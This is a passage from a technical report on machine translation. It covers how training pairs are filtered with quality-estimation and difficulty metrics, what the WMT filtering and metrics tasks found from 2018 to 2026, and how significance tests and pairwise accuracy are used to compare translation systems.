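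This step needs a neural network and usually a graphics card, but the network processes each sentence only once. If the same English sentence occurs in a German and a French corpus, its vector can be used for both. The check can't replace a quality score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a translation that broadly matches its source can still have omissions or mistranslations.

### Scoring quality and choosing a cut-off

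The QE metric runs last because it needs the most computation. It processes the source and translation together, so every pair needs its own pass through a large network. At an assumed speed of 1,000 pairs a second, scoring 293 million pairs would take more than three days, and scoring them in the opposite direction would take as long again. In *There's no Data Like Better Data*, Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) had that many English-German pairs, but scored them only from English into German and used the result for both directions.

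To test whether the scoring direction matters, Gritta and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on pairs scored in the training direction and on pairs scored in the opposite direction. Scoring in the opposite direction lowered the result on SSA-COMET, a version of COMET for African languages, by 3.1% and made the MetricX result 12.0% worse, while chrF++ rose by 0.1%. The filtering had used SSA-COMET and MetricX but not chrF++, so the real loss is uncertain.

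The developer can keep either every pair that scores above a threshold or a fixed share of the highest-scoring pairs. A threshold suits a corpus of unknown quality, because the best half of a very bad corpus is still bad. A fixed share yields a known amount of data, which makes the training budget predictable and experiments comparable. Unlike a threshold, it does not need to be tuned separately for each translation direction.

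Developers do this tuning in different ways. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, sets the threshold for each language pair 25% above the average COMET quality estimate of the professional translations in FLORES. The scale ends at about 1, so taken literally, this rule would keep nothing for pairs where those translations average more than 0.8. The developers may have meant something slightly different. The rule also depends on COMET being right when it scores a web translation well above a professional one.

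Gritta and colleagues put all scores on a common scale instead. For each direction and metric, they took the scores of human translations and found the median and the MAD, the median distance of a score from that median. Every other pair then gets

z = 0.6745 × (score − median) ÷ MAD

with the sign reversed for MetricX. If human translations have a median of 0.60 and a MAD of 0.05, a pair that scores 0.65 has a z of 0.67. Averaging z over three metrics gives one number, and 0 means typical of human work. The threshold for their final training data was 0.68, and all of that data came from a translation model, NLLB. Billions of tokens passed a bar well above the median human translation. Either NLLB translates these languages better than people do, or the metrics prefer its style. Gritta and colleagues did not settle this and call for human evaluation.

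The most direct way to choose a cut-off is to try several and train a system on each. Sloto and colleagues did this with margin scores for Estonian to Lithuanian:

| Sentence pairs kept | Lowest margin score kept | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1.048 | 20.6 |
| 3.2 million | 1.027 | 21.2 |
| 4.8 million | 1.019 | 21.1 |
| 6.4 million | 1.013 | 21.0 |
| 8.0 million | 0.900 | 20.8 |

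BLEU varied by only 0.6 points when the amount of data varied fivefold, so a developer who picks a cut-off fairly far from the best one will lose little in BLEU score.

### What the WMT filtering tasks found

WMT has also compared filters by training translation systems on the data they keep. Filtering became urgent with early neural systems, because adding the first, unfiltered versions of the web corpus ParaCrawl to their training data made their translations worse. WMT ran a filtering task every year from 2018 to 2020. According to WMT's *Shared Task* (2018), the first edition used a very noisy German–English crawl with a billion English words. Participants submitted a score for each sentence pair. The organisers took the best-scoring pairs up to 10 million words, and again up to 100 million, trained translation systems on each subset and measured their output with BLEU. They kept one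 of the two test sets secret so that nobody could win by picking sentences that resembled news. Koehn, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering*, counted seventeen participants.

The winner in 2018 was dual conditional cross-entropy, which Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Microsoft's Submission to the WMT2018 News Translation Task*, also used in an English–German system. The method needs two translation models trained on clean data, one for each direction. Each model computes a cross-entropy H, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words on the other side of the pair. The penalty for a pair is

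|H(y|x) − H(x|y)| + ½ (H(y|x) + H(x|y))

A pair with values of 3 and 3 gets a penalty of 3, while one with values of 1 and 5 gets 7, even though the average is the same. Such a gap between the two values is typical of a long sentence matched with "Click here", which is easy to predict from almost anything but doesn't help predict the long sentence.

The next two editions focused on languages with little parallel data, where it is hard to train two good translation models. A system using LASER embeddings, which come ready-made for many languages, won in 2019. Of the three systems that Peter and colleagues name as the best in 2020, two used pretrained multilingual models and the third was an improved Bicleaner, a classifier that predicts whether one sentence is a translation of the other.

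In 2023 WMT widened the task to data curation, which includes finding the sentence pairs. Only two teams entered. Both averaged about 21 BLEU over four test sets, which beat a baseline that matched sentences by raw cosine similarity. The organisers' own margin-score system reached 23.0. Both teams had started from the weaker cosine matches, so their lower scores don't show that their filters were poor. Sloto and colleagues expect the same filters to improve the margin-score data too.

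### Peter and colleagues' test of QE filtering

Most of these methods look for pairs that aren't translations at all, but a QE metric can also rank real translations by quality. In *Verdi*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2021) cleaned a corpus with a QE score and got a better system with fewer training resources than with the unfiltered data. Peter and colleagues, at Google, later ran a much larger test on the official WMT data, which the WMT organisers had already cleaned: 292.8 million pairs for English and German, 55.2 million for English and Chinese, and 33.9 million for English and Japanese.

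The researchers cut each corpus in half in four ways: at random, with Bicleaner, with COMETKiwi, and with BLEURTQE, a QE metric of their own. They then trained a translation model from scratch on each half and on the full corpus. These are the COMET scores, times 100, on the WMT 2023 test sets:

| Direction | Full corpus | Random half | Bicleaner | COMETKiwi | BLEURTQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
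| English to German | 81.8 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| German to English | 83.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| English to Japanese | 82.3 | 80.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| Japanese to English | 75.9 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| English to Chinese | 79.7 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Chinese to English | 74.7 | 74.2 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

In every translation direction, systems trained on half the data, selected with a QE metric, scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher than systems trained on all of it. Bicleaner helped less, partly because ParaCrawl, a large part of the German corpus, had already been filtered with it. BLEU mostly moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. For English to German, it rose from 38.2 to 40.9 with either QE metric. For English to Chinese, COMETKiwi filtering raised it by 0.6, and for Chinese to English, BLEURTQE filtering lowered it by 0.2. Peter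 and colleagues report no human ratings of the translations, and the metric used to measure the gains was trained on much the same ratings as the two used to select the data.

The researchers read many of the German–English pairs on which the filters disagreed. BLEURTQE rejected thousands of pairs that Bicleaner had kept, in which the two sentences were similar but not translations of each other. In one, the English side is "Flights from Tallinn to Stockholm" and the German side gives Friedrichshafen as the destination. In another, a sentence about EU spending in Germany is paired with one about the Netherlands that gives a different sum. A system trained on such pairs could learn to change names and numbers in otherwise fluent sentences. BLEURTQE also rejected clumsy text that was probably machine output.

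The QE metric did much worse on cruder noise. For each type of noise, Peter and colleagues mixed 200,000 damaged English–German pairs with the same number of originals and had each filter keep the better-scoring half. A perfect filter would keep none of the damaged pairs, and random choice would keep half of them.

| Type of damage | Kept by BLEURTQE | Kept by Bicleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched sentences | 8.1% | 5.6% |
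| Shuffled words in the source | 24.3% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled words in the translation | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Wrong language | 43.8% | 0% |
| Untranslated, source copied | 47.6% | 0% |
| Untranslated, target copied | 63.8% | 0% |
| Source cut short | 35.2% | 13.9% |
| Translation cut short | 13.4% | 7.5% |

BLEURTQE did no better than chance on copied text. Like COMETKiwi, it has no input that specifies the target language. This is the best argument that language identification and noise removal must come before QE scoring, which can then make finer distinctions among the remaining sentence pairs.

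Using both filters at the same strength removed too much data. Only about a third of the data passed both, and German-to-English translation scored 0.6 BLEURT points lower than with BLEURTQE alone.

### What developers publish

Peter and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Most developers now start from a large language model that already translates well, and filtering helps them less. *Command A Translate* (Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Cohere prepared the data for a model with 111 billion parameters. The developers used whole documents because sentence pairs had brought no improvement in early trials. They filtered the data with rules and fastText, then dropped the quarter of each corpus with the lowest QE scores, but found that quality filtering brought only minor gains.

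The developers added a difficulty filter because, they say, the model had little to learn from most of the data. In a random sample of 100,000 documents, the human translation was better than the base model's in only 8.2%. The filter uses a version of Sentinel, the metric from *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), which predicts from the source text alone how hard a passage is to translate. Among the 100,000 hardest documents, the human translation was better in 20.1%. Broken text also counts as difficult, so the developers ran this step only on data that had passed the others. They then removed the easiest quarter of that data.

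In the last step they kept only documents, or parts of them, for which a QE metric scored the human translation higher than the model's, and trained the model to favour the human version. The final set had 126,000 documents, about 120 million tokens. Filtering this way gives the metric a lot of influence. If the model translates literally and the human freely, a metric that favours literal text will lead the filter to drop an example the model could have learned from.

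Cohere's next model relied even less on existing translations. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that the developers used human-translated pairs only in the first of five training steps. Later steps used output from other models that scored above 70 out of 100 from an LLM judge with the GEMBA-ESA prompt. Average quality rose from 71.3% to 81.8% over the five steps. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the filter, because the training method changed at each step and GEMBA-ESA was used both to filter the data and to measure the result.

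*Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (2026) combines quality and difficulty differently. It ranks each pair by its squared COMETKiwi score multiplied by its Sentinel difficulty. Because of the square, a pair with half the COMETKiwi score needs four times the difficulty to rank equally, which keeps out text that is hard only because it is garbled. The method selects the top 10,000 pairs from each domain, so pairs from small domains don't compete with pairs from large ones.

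| Recipe | Score | What the developers keep |
|---|---|---|
| *Command A Translate* | QE, then source difficulty | All but the lowest quarter by QE and the easiest quarter of the rest, then cases where the human translation scores higher |
| *North Small Translate* | GEMBA-ESA | Machine translations above 70 |
| *Reasoning about In-Context Samples* | COMETKiwi² × difficulty | Top 10,000 pairs per domain |
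| *TildeOpen LLM* | COMET quality estimate | Pairs 25% above the FLORES average for the language pair |
| *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* | Average z of three metrics | Machine translations with z of at least 0.68 |

Gritta and colleagues report the largest reduction in training data. Their model trained on 44.9 billion tokens of unfiltered open-source data scored 0.528 on SSA-COMET, and one trained on 1.76 billion filtered tokens scored 0.530. Filtering therefore gave about the same result with 96% less training text, although it still required scoring all the raw pairs. SSA-COMET was also one of the three metrics in the filter. When the same team compared filtered data with randomly chosen data, chrF++ improved by little more than 1% at best.

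### How much quality a score can add

Some simple arithmetic shows why even a severe filter may add little. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow normal distributions, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and that the correlation between them is ρ. A developer keeps the share p with the highest scores. If t is the cut-off and φ(t) the height of the normal curve at that point, the kept pairs have

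average score = φ(t) ÷ p

average true quality = ρ × φ(t) ÷ p

Suppose the quality score and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, and the filter keeps the top 10% of sentence pairs by score. The cutoff t is then 1.282 standard deviations above the mean score, and the standard normal density there, φ(t), is 0.1755. Dividing that density by the fraction kept, 0.10, shows that filtering raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations. Average true quality rises by 0.4 times as much, or only 0.70 standard deviations.

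| Share kept | Pairs left from 100 million | Rise in average score | Rise in true quality (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 million | 0.424 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 50 million | 0.798 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 10 million | 1.755 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1 million | 2.665 | 1.07 |

On these assumptions, about 23% of the pairs in the top 10% by score are worse than the average pair in the original corpus. The filter also discards about 73% of the pairs that are truly in the best 10%. Dropping only the lowest quarter, as Cohere did, raises quality by 0.17, which is consistent with the small gains it saw.

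A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Peter and colleagues measured correlations of 0.38 to 0.51 between the scores of three QE metrics and expert ratings of single translations. For WMT's 2026 data, *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports 0.426 for COMETKiwi on a related measure and 0.744 for the team's own LLM judge. At a correlation of 0.744, the top 10% of pairs would average 1.31 standard deviations above the corpus mean in quality, compared with 0.70 at a correlation of 0.4. Running an LLM over hundreds of millions of pairs takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to apply it only to pairs that have passed the surface rules, as in *MERIT*.

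These correlations come from the output of translation systems, most of it decent. A raw crawl varies more in quality, so a metric that detects obvious mismatches would correlate better with human ratings there. Noise in the human ratings also lowers the measured correlations.

### What a bad filter removes

A metric's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of text, so filtering changes the make-up of the data as well as wasting good translations. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats errors as random. Suppose a corpus covers two languages with equally good translations, but the metric's average is 0.75 for one and 0.45 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. A threshold of 0.60 for both languages keeps 93% of the first and 7% of the second. Gritta and colleagues warn that the metrics they used were trained on only some of the languages they filtered,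 and that nobody has studied the effect on the others.

Filtering can remove domains in the same way. Peter and colleagues found that BLEURTQE rejected many Bible verses that Bicleaner kept, probably because the archaic wording was unlike anything in BLEURTQE's training data. Few users need archaic German, but the metric may also reject legal formulas, poetry and dialect, which are unusual in the same sense. Free translations may be removed too. If a translator replaces an English idiom with a local one that shares none of its words, both the embedding check and the QE metric may score the pair low. The model then learns mainly from literal translations.

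Evaluation may miss such losses. A test set with no legal text can't show a weakness in legal text, and a metric that filtered the corpus may bring the same bias to scoring the output, as in the Egyptian Arabic example. On one of Peter and colleagues' test sets, drawn from talks at a scientific conference, COMETKiwi filtering left the English-to-Chinese COMET score almost unchanged, at 84.1 instead of 84.2, while BLEU fell from 52.5 to 47.9 and chrF from 47.1 to 42.2. Training on a random half of the corpus lowered BLEU about as much, so the likely cause is the missing data rather than the QE metric's choice of what to keep. The filtered system may have lost technical terms, or it may have found good wordings that differ from the reference. Only human raters could tell which, and the COMET score alone would not have shown a need to ask them.

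### Auditing a filter

A developer can look for such losses by inspecting the rejected pairs before the main training run. A reasonable start is to draw 200 kept and 200 rejected pairs at random in each important translation direction, mix them, and have fluent speakers rate them without knowing which were kept. The developer should also record each pair's source, to see whether most of the good rejected text comes from one website, domain or language variety. Rating extra pairs from just above and below the cut-off helps to decide whether to move it.

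Ratings of kept and rejected pairs have to be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a filter keeps 10 million pairs out of 100 million, and raters find 80% of a sample of the kept pairs and 30% of a sample of the rejected pairs good. The filter has then kept about 8 million good pairs and thrown away about 27 million, or 77% of all the good pairs in the corpus, even though the unweighted ratings make it look effective. If the rejected sample contains 200 pairs, the 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the number of good pairs lost is between about 21 and 33 million.

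Ratings can't show whether the rejected pairs would have improved the model. To test that, the developer can train small models on equal amounts of kept, rejected and randomly chosen data, and another on the whole corpus. If the model trained on rejected pairs does nearly as well as the one trained on kept pairs, the score isn't separating useful data from useless data. If the model trained on random pairs does as well as the one trained on kept pairs, the gain comes from having less data to process, and the QE step is a waste of money. The test texts should include the domains and varieties found among the rejected pairs, and human raters should compare at least some of the output.

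Results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Cohere found that ordinary fine-tuning on its parallel data improved a model with 7 billion parameters but not the one with 111 billion. A filter that clearly fails with a small model is probably not worth trying on a large one, but one that succeeds still needs testing on a model closer to the final size.

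## Deciding whether one system is better than another

Experiments with filtering, like most work on translation systems, end by comparing two average scores to decide which system is better. In the test by Gritta and colleagues, for example, the model trained on filtered data led by 0.002 on SSA-COMET. By itself, this lead shows only that the model's output scored higher on average on the sentences tested. A significance test can estimate whether the lead would hold on other sentences of the same kind, but not whether people would prefer that model's translations, which depends on how well the metric's scores match human judgments.

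*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. Almost three-quarters used BLEU as their only metric, although researchers proposed at least 108 metrics over the same decade that they described as better. A growing share of the papers claimed progress based on a difference in BLEU scores, without a significance test or a human evaluation. Many also copied other systems' scores from earlier papers without checking that they came from the same data.

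### From two averages to a significance test

To compare two systems fairly, a developer scores both on the same test set, which neither has seen in training, and with the same installation of the metric, since changing the software release alone can move a COMET average by 0.04. The developer then subtracts one system's average score from the other's, but keeps the individual segment scores because the significance test uses the difference between the two systems on each segment.

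Suppose system A's scores on five sentences, on a scale of 0 to 100, differ from system B's by +4, +2, −1, +3 and +2, so A leads by 2 points on average. A permutation test assumes that the systems are equally good, in which case each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. Five differences allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and only two of them, the observed one and the one with all five differences positive, give an average of 2 or more. The p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large between equal systems, is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. With hundreds of sentences there are too many combinations to list, so a program tries 1,000 or more at random.

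The paired bootstrap tests nearly the same thing. The program builds a new test set of the same size by drawing segments at random from the old one, so some segments appear more than once and others are left out. It does this 1,000 times and records the gap for each new set. If A leads in 970 of the 1,000 sets, the evidence is about as strong as a p-value of 0.03. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps also gives a plausible range for the true gap, which is more useful than a p-value alone.

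Both tests are paired, meaning that they compare the systems segment by segment. This matters because a sentence that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. If each system's COMET scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, then the differences have a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.10² × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.063

With 500 segments, a gap of about 0.005 is then significant in a paired one-sided test. In an unpaired test, the gap would have to be about 0.010.

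The usual versions of these tests treat segments as independent, which is often untrue. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes a WMT test set whose 206 literary segments for English to German came from only eight documents. A system that mistranslates a character's name will probably repeat the mistake throughout the story. Resampling whole documents allows for this but gives a wider range.

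Comparing many systems also increases the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so if all twenty were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still find a difference in nine or ten pairs on average. A developer who tries 20 versions of a model and reports the best one makes a similar error. Choosing the version on separate data and using the test set only once avoids this.

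A system that translates in many language directions needs a test for each. In experiments with nine metrics, *XQ-MEval* shows that metric scores averaged over several languages can be inconsistent with human judgement.

### How large a gap people notice

A large enough test set makes almost any gap statistically significant. In the example above, using 10,000 segments instead of 500 would lower the COMET gap needed for significance from 0.005 to 0.001. *Evaluating Small Language Models for English-to-Portuguese Translation* reports that storing the models' weights in 4 bits changed the scores significantly in about half of the configurations, but the effects ranged from negligible to small. Many users would never notice this loss, even though it is real.

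In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) examined how large a score difference between two systems must be, on each metric, for people to notice a difference in quality. Using ToShip23, a large collection of human judgements, they measured how often people agreed with a metric's choice of the better system at a given score difference. They found that this relation changed less with the size of the test set than p-values did.

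Lavie and colleagues made a similar calculation with the WMT 2025 data, pooling 14 translation directions. They tested whether the human scores of each pair of systems differed significantly, then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human scores for each gap in metric score. A second curve gives the probability that the gap in metric score is itself significant. The table shows the gap at which each curve reaches 80%.

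| Metric | Gap for a significant metric difference | Gap for a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GEMBA-v2 (LLM judge) | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A COMET gain of 0.005 will usually pass a significance test, but a clear human preference becomes likely only when the gain is more than three times as large. For COMETKiwi, the gain that makes a clear human preference likely is ten times the gain needed for statistical significance. Researchers have commonly treated a gain of half a BLEU point as meaningful, but a BLEU gain usually has to be larger than that just to be statistically significant.

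These thresholds are rough. They pool translation directions in which the metrics' scores have different ranges, and the annotators rated only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. Lavie and colleagues also counted a metric's choice as correct when human raters preferred the other system, but not by a significant margin, which probably makes the thresholds too low. They warn against using the thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation. A gap below the threshold isn't evidence that two systems are equal, because the metric may be unable to detect a difference between them.

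### Pairwise accuracy

A metric's usefulness for comparing systems depends on how often it chooses the same system as people do. Researchers used to measure this with Pearson correlation, which one very bad system can distort. Suppose people give four systems 80, 81, 82 and 83 points, and a metric gives them 83, 82, 81 and 80, the reverse order. The correlation is −1. If a fifth system gets 40 from both, the correlation rises to 0.99, although the metric still gets every comparison among the first four wrong. WMT had such an outlier in 2024, a deliberately weak English-to-German system with 13.5 error points per segment, when no other system had more than 5.1. Freitag and colleagues left it out of their calculations.

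Pairwise accuracy avoids most of the problem because it counts only the pairs of systems that the metric and people put in the same order. In the example it is 4 out of 10, because the metric is right only about the pairs that include the bad system. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) credits the measure to *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), which used 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems, far more than earlier work. COMET put 83.4% of pairs in the same order as the human judges did, and BLEU 74.6%. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad decisions about which ones to release.

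Pairwise accuracy treats every pair alike. If two systems are so close that the human order is almost random, the metric gains or loses a full point by luck. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares p-values instead of orders. For each pair, a one-sided test on the human scores gives a p-value near 0 if system A is clearly better, near 1 if B is clearly better, and about 0.5 if they are level. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. Then

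SPA = the average over all pairs of 1 − |human p − metric p|

| Human p | Metric p | Plain accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the metric scores and human ratings both favour A, but the metric scores do so with much less certainty, so the metric loses 0.28. In the third row, the two favour different systems, but both rate the pair as nearly equal, so the metric loses almost nothing. In the last row, the metric is penalised because its scores show near-total certainty about a difference that people could barely detect.

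SPA can't be read as a percentage of correct decisions, because a metric that always returns 0.5 gets an SPA of 0.5 even when people are certain about every pair. When Lavie and colleagues calculated SPA and plain accuracy on the 2025 data, the scores differed by at most 0.033 and the rankings of the metrics were very similar. SPA separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for plain accuracy.

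### Ties and sentinel metrics

Ties complicate comparisons between single translations. Two flawless translations both get an MQM score of 0, but a neural metric might give them 0.873 and 0.871. WMT uses a method by Deutsch and colleagues (2023) that treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and picks the threshold that gives each metric its best result. The accuracy is then

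(pairs in the right order + ties recognised) ÷ all pairs

where each pair consists of two translations of the same source.

This measure can overstate a metric's quality when people give many ties. The clearest evidence comes from sentinel metrics, which Perrella and colleagues (2024) built to lack information that any sound evaluation needs. One of them, sentinel-src, predicts quality from the source text alone. It gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so every pair counts as a tie, and its accuracy equals the share of pairs that people tied. For English to Spanish in 2024, that share was 68.0%. BLEU also got 68.0%, and the best of the 26 metrics got 68.9%, so the measure barely separated a good metric from one that ignores the translation.

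Another sentinel, sentinel-cand, scores the translation without access to the source or the reference. It can measure fluency, and may have learned to recognise the style of certain systems, but it can't check whether a translation matches the source's meaning. Its average SPA in 2024 was 0.739, slightly above COMETKiwi's 0.734 and well above chrF's 0.699. In 2025 it beat COMETKiwi again, by 0.572 to 0.526. COMETKiwi's access to the source may therefore add little when a developer uses it to rank systems, at least the kinds of systems WMT tested.

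### The learned metrics' lead, 2022 to 2024

For several years the WMT results favoured learned metrics. The organisers subtitled their 2022 findings *Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust*. According to *TQLite* (2026), the 2022 test set had translations from 54 human and machine sources, with expert MQM ratings. Across different kinds of text, learned metrics agreed with the experts better than BLEU or chrF did. That year's overall score averaged 201 measures of agreement, and the organisers cut the number to ten in 2023 and six in 2024.

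By 2024 many of the competing systems were LLMs, so Freitag and colleagues tested whether metrics trained on the output of older systems could still judge them. They collected MQM ratings for English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, and scored each metric by averaging its SPA and its accuracy on single translations. MetaMetrics-MT, a weighted combination of other metrics, had the highest score at 0.725, but MetricX-24 (0.721) and xCOMET (0.719) were statistically tied with it. The learned metrics kept their lead over the older ones, with COMET-22 scoring 0.688, compared with 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

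GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge with no training on human ratings, scored 0.711. It had the highest SPA of all the primary entries for Spanish and nearly the highest for Chinese, but did worse than COMET-22 for German. The organisers note that the fine-tuned metrics had no training data for the Spanish and Chinese directions, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The result suggested that LLM judges would do relatively well once WMT moved beyond the language pairs with many past ratings.

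### Simple baselines overtake learned metrics in 2025

WMT made that move the next year. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 evaluators in 16 directions: English into Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Chinese, Italian and Korean; Czech into German and Ukrainian; and Japanese into Chinese. Human raters used MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, and ESA for the rest. The averages below cover the 14 directions with references.

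| Evaluator | SPA for systems | Accuracy on single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (reasoning LLM with reference) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| GEMBA-v2 (LLM judge) | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
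| sentinel-src | 0.509 | 0.193 |

BLEU ranked systems better than COMET-22 and was also slightly ahead on single translations. YiSi-1, which came first on single translations, compares the output's word vectors with the reference's and isn't trained on human ratings. Most LLM judges did much worse on single translations than on whole systems, probably because LLMs use few distinct scores. If a judge gives two translations 85 each, the pair counts as a tie, but human raters scored only about 19% of pairs in this data as ties. Averaging over a test set reveals differences between systems that the rounded scores hide on single translations.

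Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the simple baselines surprising and do not fully explain it. The texts were harder and longer than before, each translation direction had fewer segments, and the languages and translation quality varied more. Some systems had also been tuned on COMET-like scores, which accounts for part of COMET's poor result. Switching from SPA to plain pairwise accuracy made no difference.

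The baselines' success depended on good references. Where the reference ranked only in the middle, as it did for Russian, Chinese and Czech-to-German, chrF's agreement with human judgments was 0.15 lower than where the reference ranked first. GPT-4.1's agreement was only 0.03 lower. For Italian and Maasai, where evaluators had no reference, GEMBA-v2 was the best metric at ranking systems, with an SPA of 0.764. MetricX-25 scored 0.583 and COMETKiwi 0.517, both below sentinel-cand's 0.593.

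A metric that ranks systems well can still miss individual translations that are very bad. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each evaluator detected translations that people scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were actually bad. For Serbian, where some systems had written in the wrong script, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%. These figures are optimistic because each evaluator's threshold for flagging was chosen to give its best result on the same data.

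### LLM judges and chrF in 2026

The 2026 task covered still more languages. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, count 21 directions, including English into Thai, Kazakh, Armenian and Northern Sámi. Machine Translate lists the findings paper, by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, under a title that ends *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*. *Hy-MT3* reprints some of its results for eight priority directions. They make it possible to follow several metrics over three years:

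| Evaluator | SPA 2024 (3 directions) | SPA 2025 (14 directions) | SPA 2026 (8 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best LLM judge listed | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.669 | 0.784 | 0.885 |
| BERTScore | 0.712 | 0.770 | 0.858 |
| COMET-22 | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.734 | 0.526 | 0.724 |

Reading down a column is safer than reading across a row, because the languages, systems and human ratings changed every year. Garland and Berger (2026) point out in *Pterodactyl* that the contrastive form of ESA was new in 2026 and that nobody could know beforehand how its scores would relate to earlier ones. COMET-22 is the same model in all three columns, so its fall and recovery come from changes in the material it scored. The best LLM judges were GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. spBLEU is BLEU with a tokeniser that suits many languages,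 and BERTScore compares word vectors much as YiSi-1 does.

chrF again ranked systems better than COMET-22. On single translations the two were almost level. The measure there was new: it correlates the size of the metric's preference between two translations with the size of the annotator's, for translations shown on the same screen. COMET-22 got 0.610, chrF 0.601, xCOMET 0.540 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.736. The references may have helped chrF. In WMT (2026), the organisers announced that they would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected, and these may share more wording with other machine output than a translation written from scratch. A developer with only human references should not count on the same result.

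Tencent's researchers conclude that LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics, but their results include an exception. gemba-poly, a judge built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.697 over the two measures, below chrF's 0.746 and COMET-22's 0.736, so the choice of model and prompt matters. However, *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters outperformed traditional neural metrics at ranking systems. Such models would let a team evaluate confidential text without sending it to an outside company.

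### Close competitors at the top

An SPA of 0.92 or a pairwise accuracy of 90% sounds sufficient for choosing the best system, but these averages include many easy pairs. Suppose ten systems are each one point apart in true quality, and the metric's error in the gap between any two systems follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that it orders a pair correctly depends on the gap:

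| Pair | True gap | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 point | 69% |
| First and third | 2 points | 84% |
| First and fifth | 4 points | 98% |
| First and tenth | 9 points | Almost 100% |

The metric's expected accuracy is 90% over all 45 pairs of systems, but only 74% among the top three systems. The chance that the truly best system also gets the highest score is below 69%, because it has to outscore several close rivals at once. Adding a few weak systems would raise the overall accuracy without making the choice among the top systems more reliable.

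The WMT data from 2024 are consistent with this. For English to Spanish, the systems in the calculation ranged from only 0.12 to 1.52 error points per segment, compared with 1.22 to 6.60 for Japanese to Chinese. The highest SPA of any primary metric was 0.838 for Spanish and 0.911 for Chinese, while BLEU's was 0.512 for Spanish and 0.740 for Chinese. A lack of training data can't explain the difference, since both directions were new to the metrics. The closeness of the Spanish systems is the most likely cause, but the two directions also differ in language and annotators.

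Strong systems are also hard to compare because the standard for judging them becomes uncertain. A metric that uses a reference can't properly score a translation that is better than the reference. Human evaluation methods can give inconsistent rankings too, as *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found when it derived both MQM-style and ESA-style scores from the same detailed annotations. The result can also depend on the kind of text. In the 2024 English-to-German ratings, Claude 3.5 had the fewest errors on news but came twelfth of 19 overall, largely because of its speech translations, which annotators had judged against an automatic transcript that contained errors.

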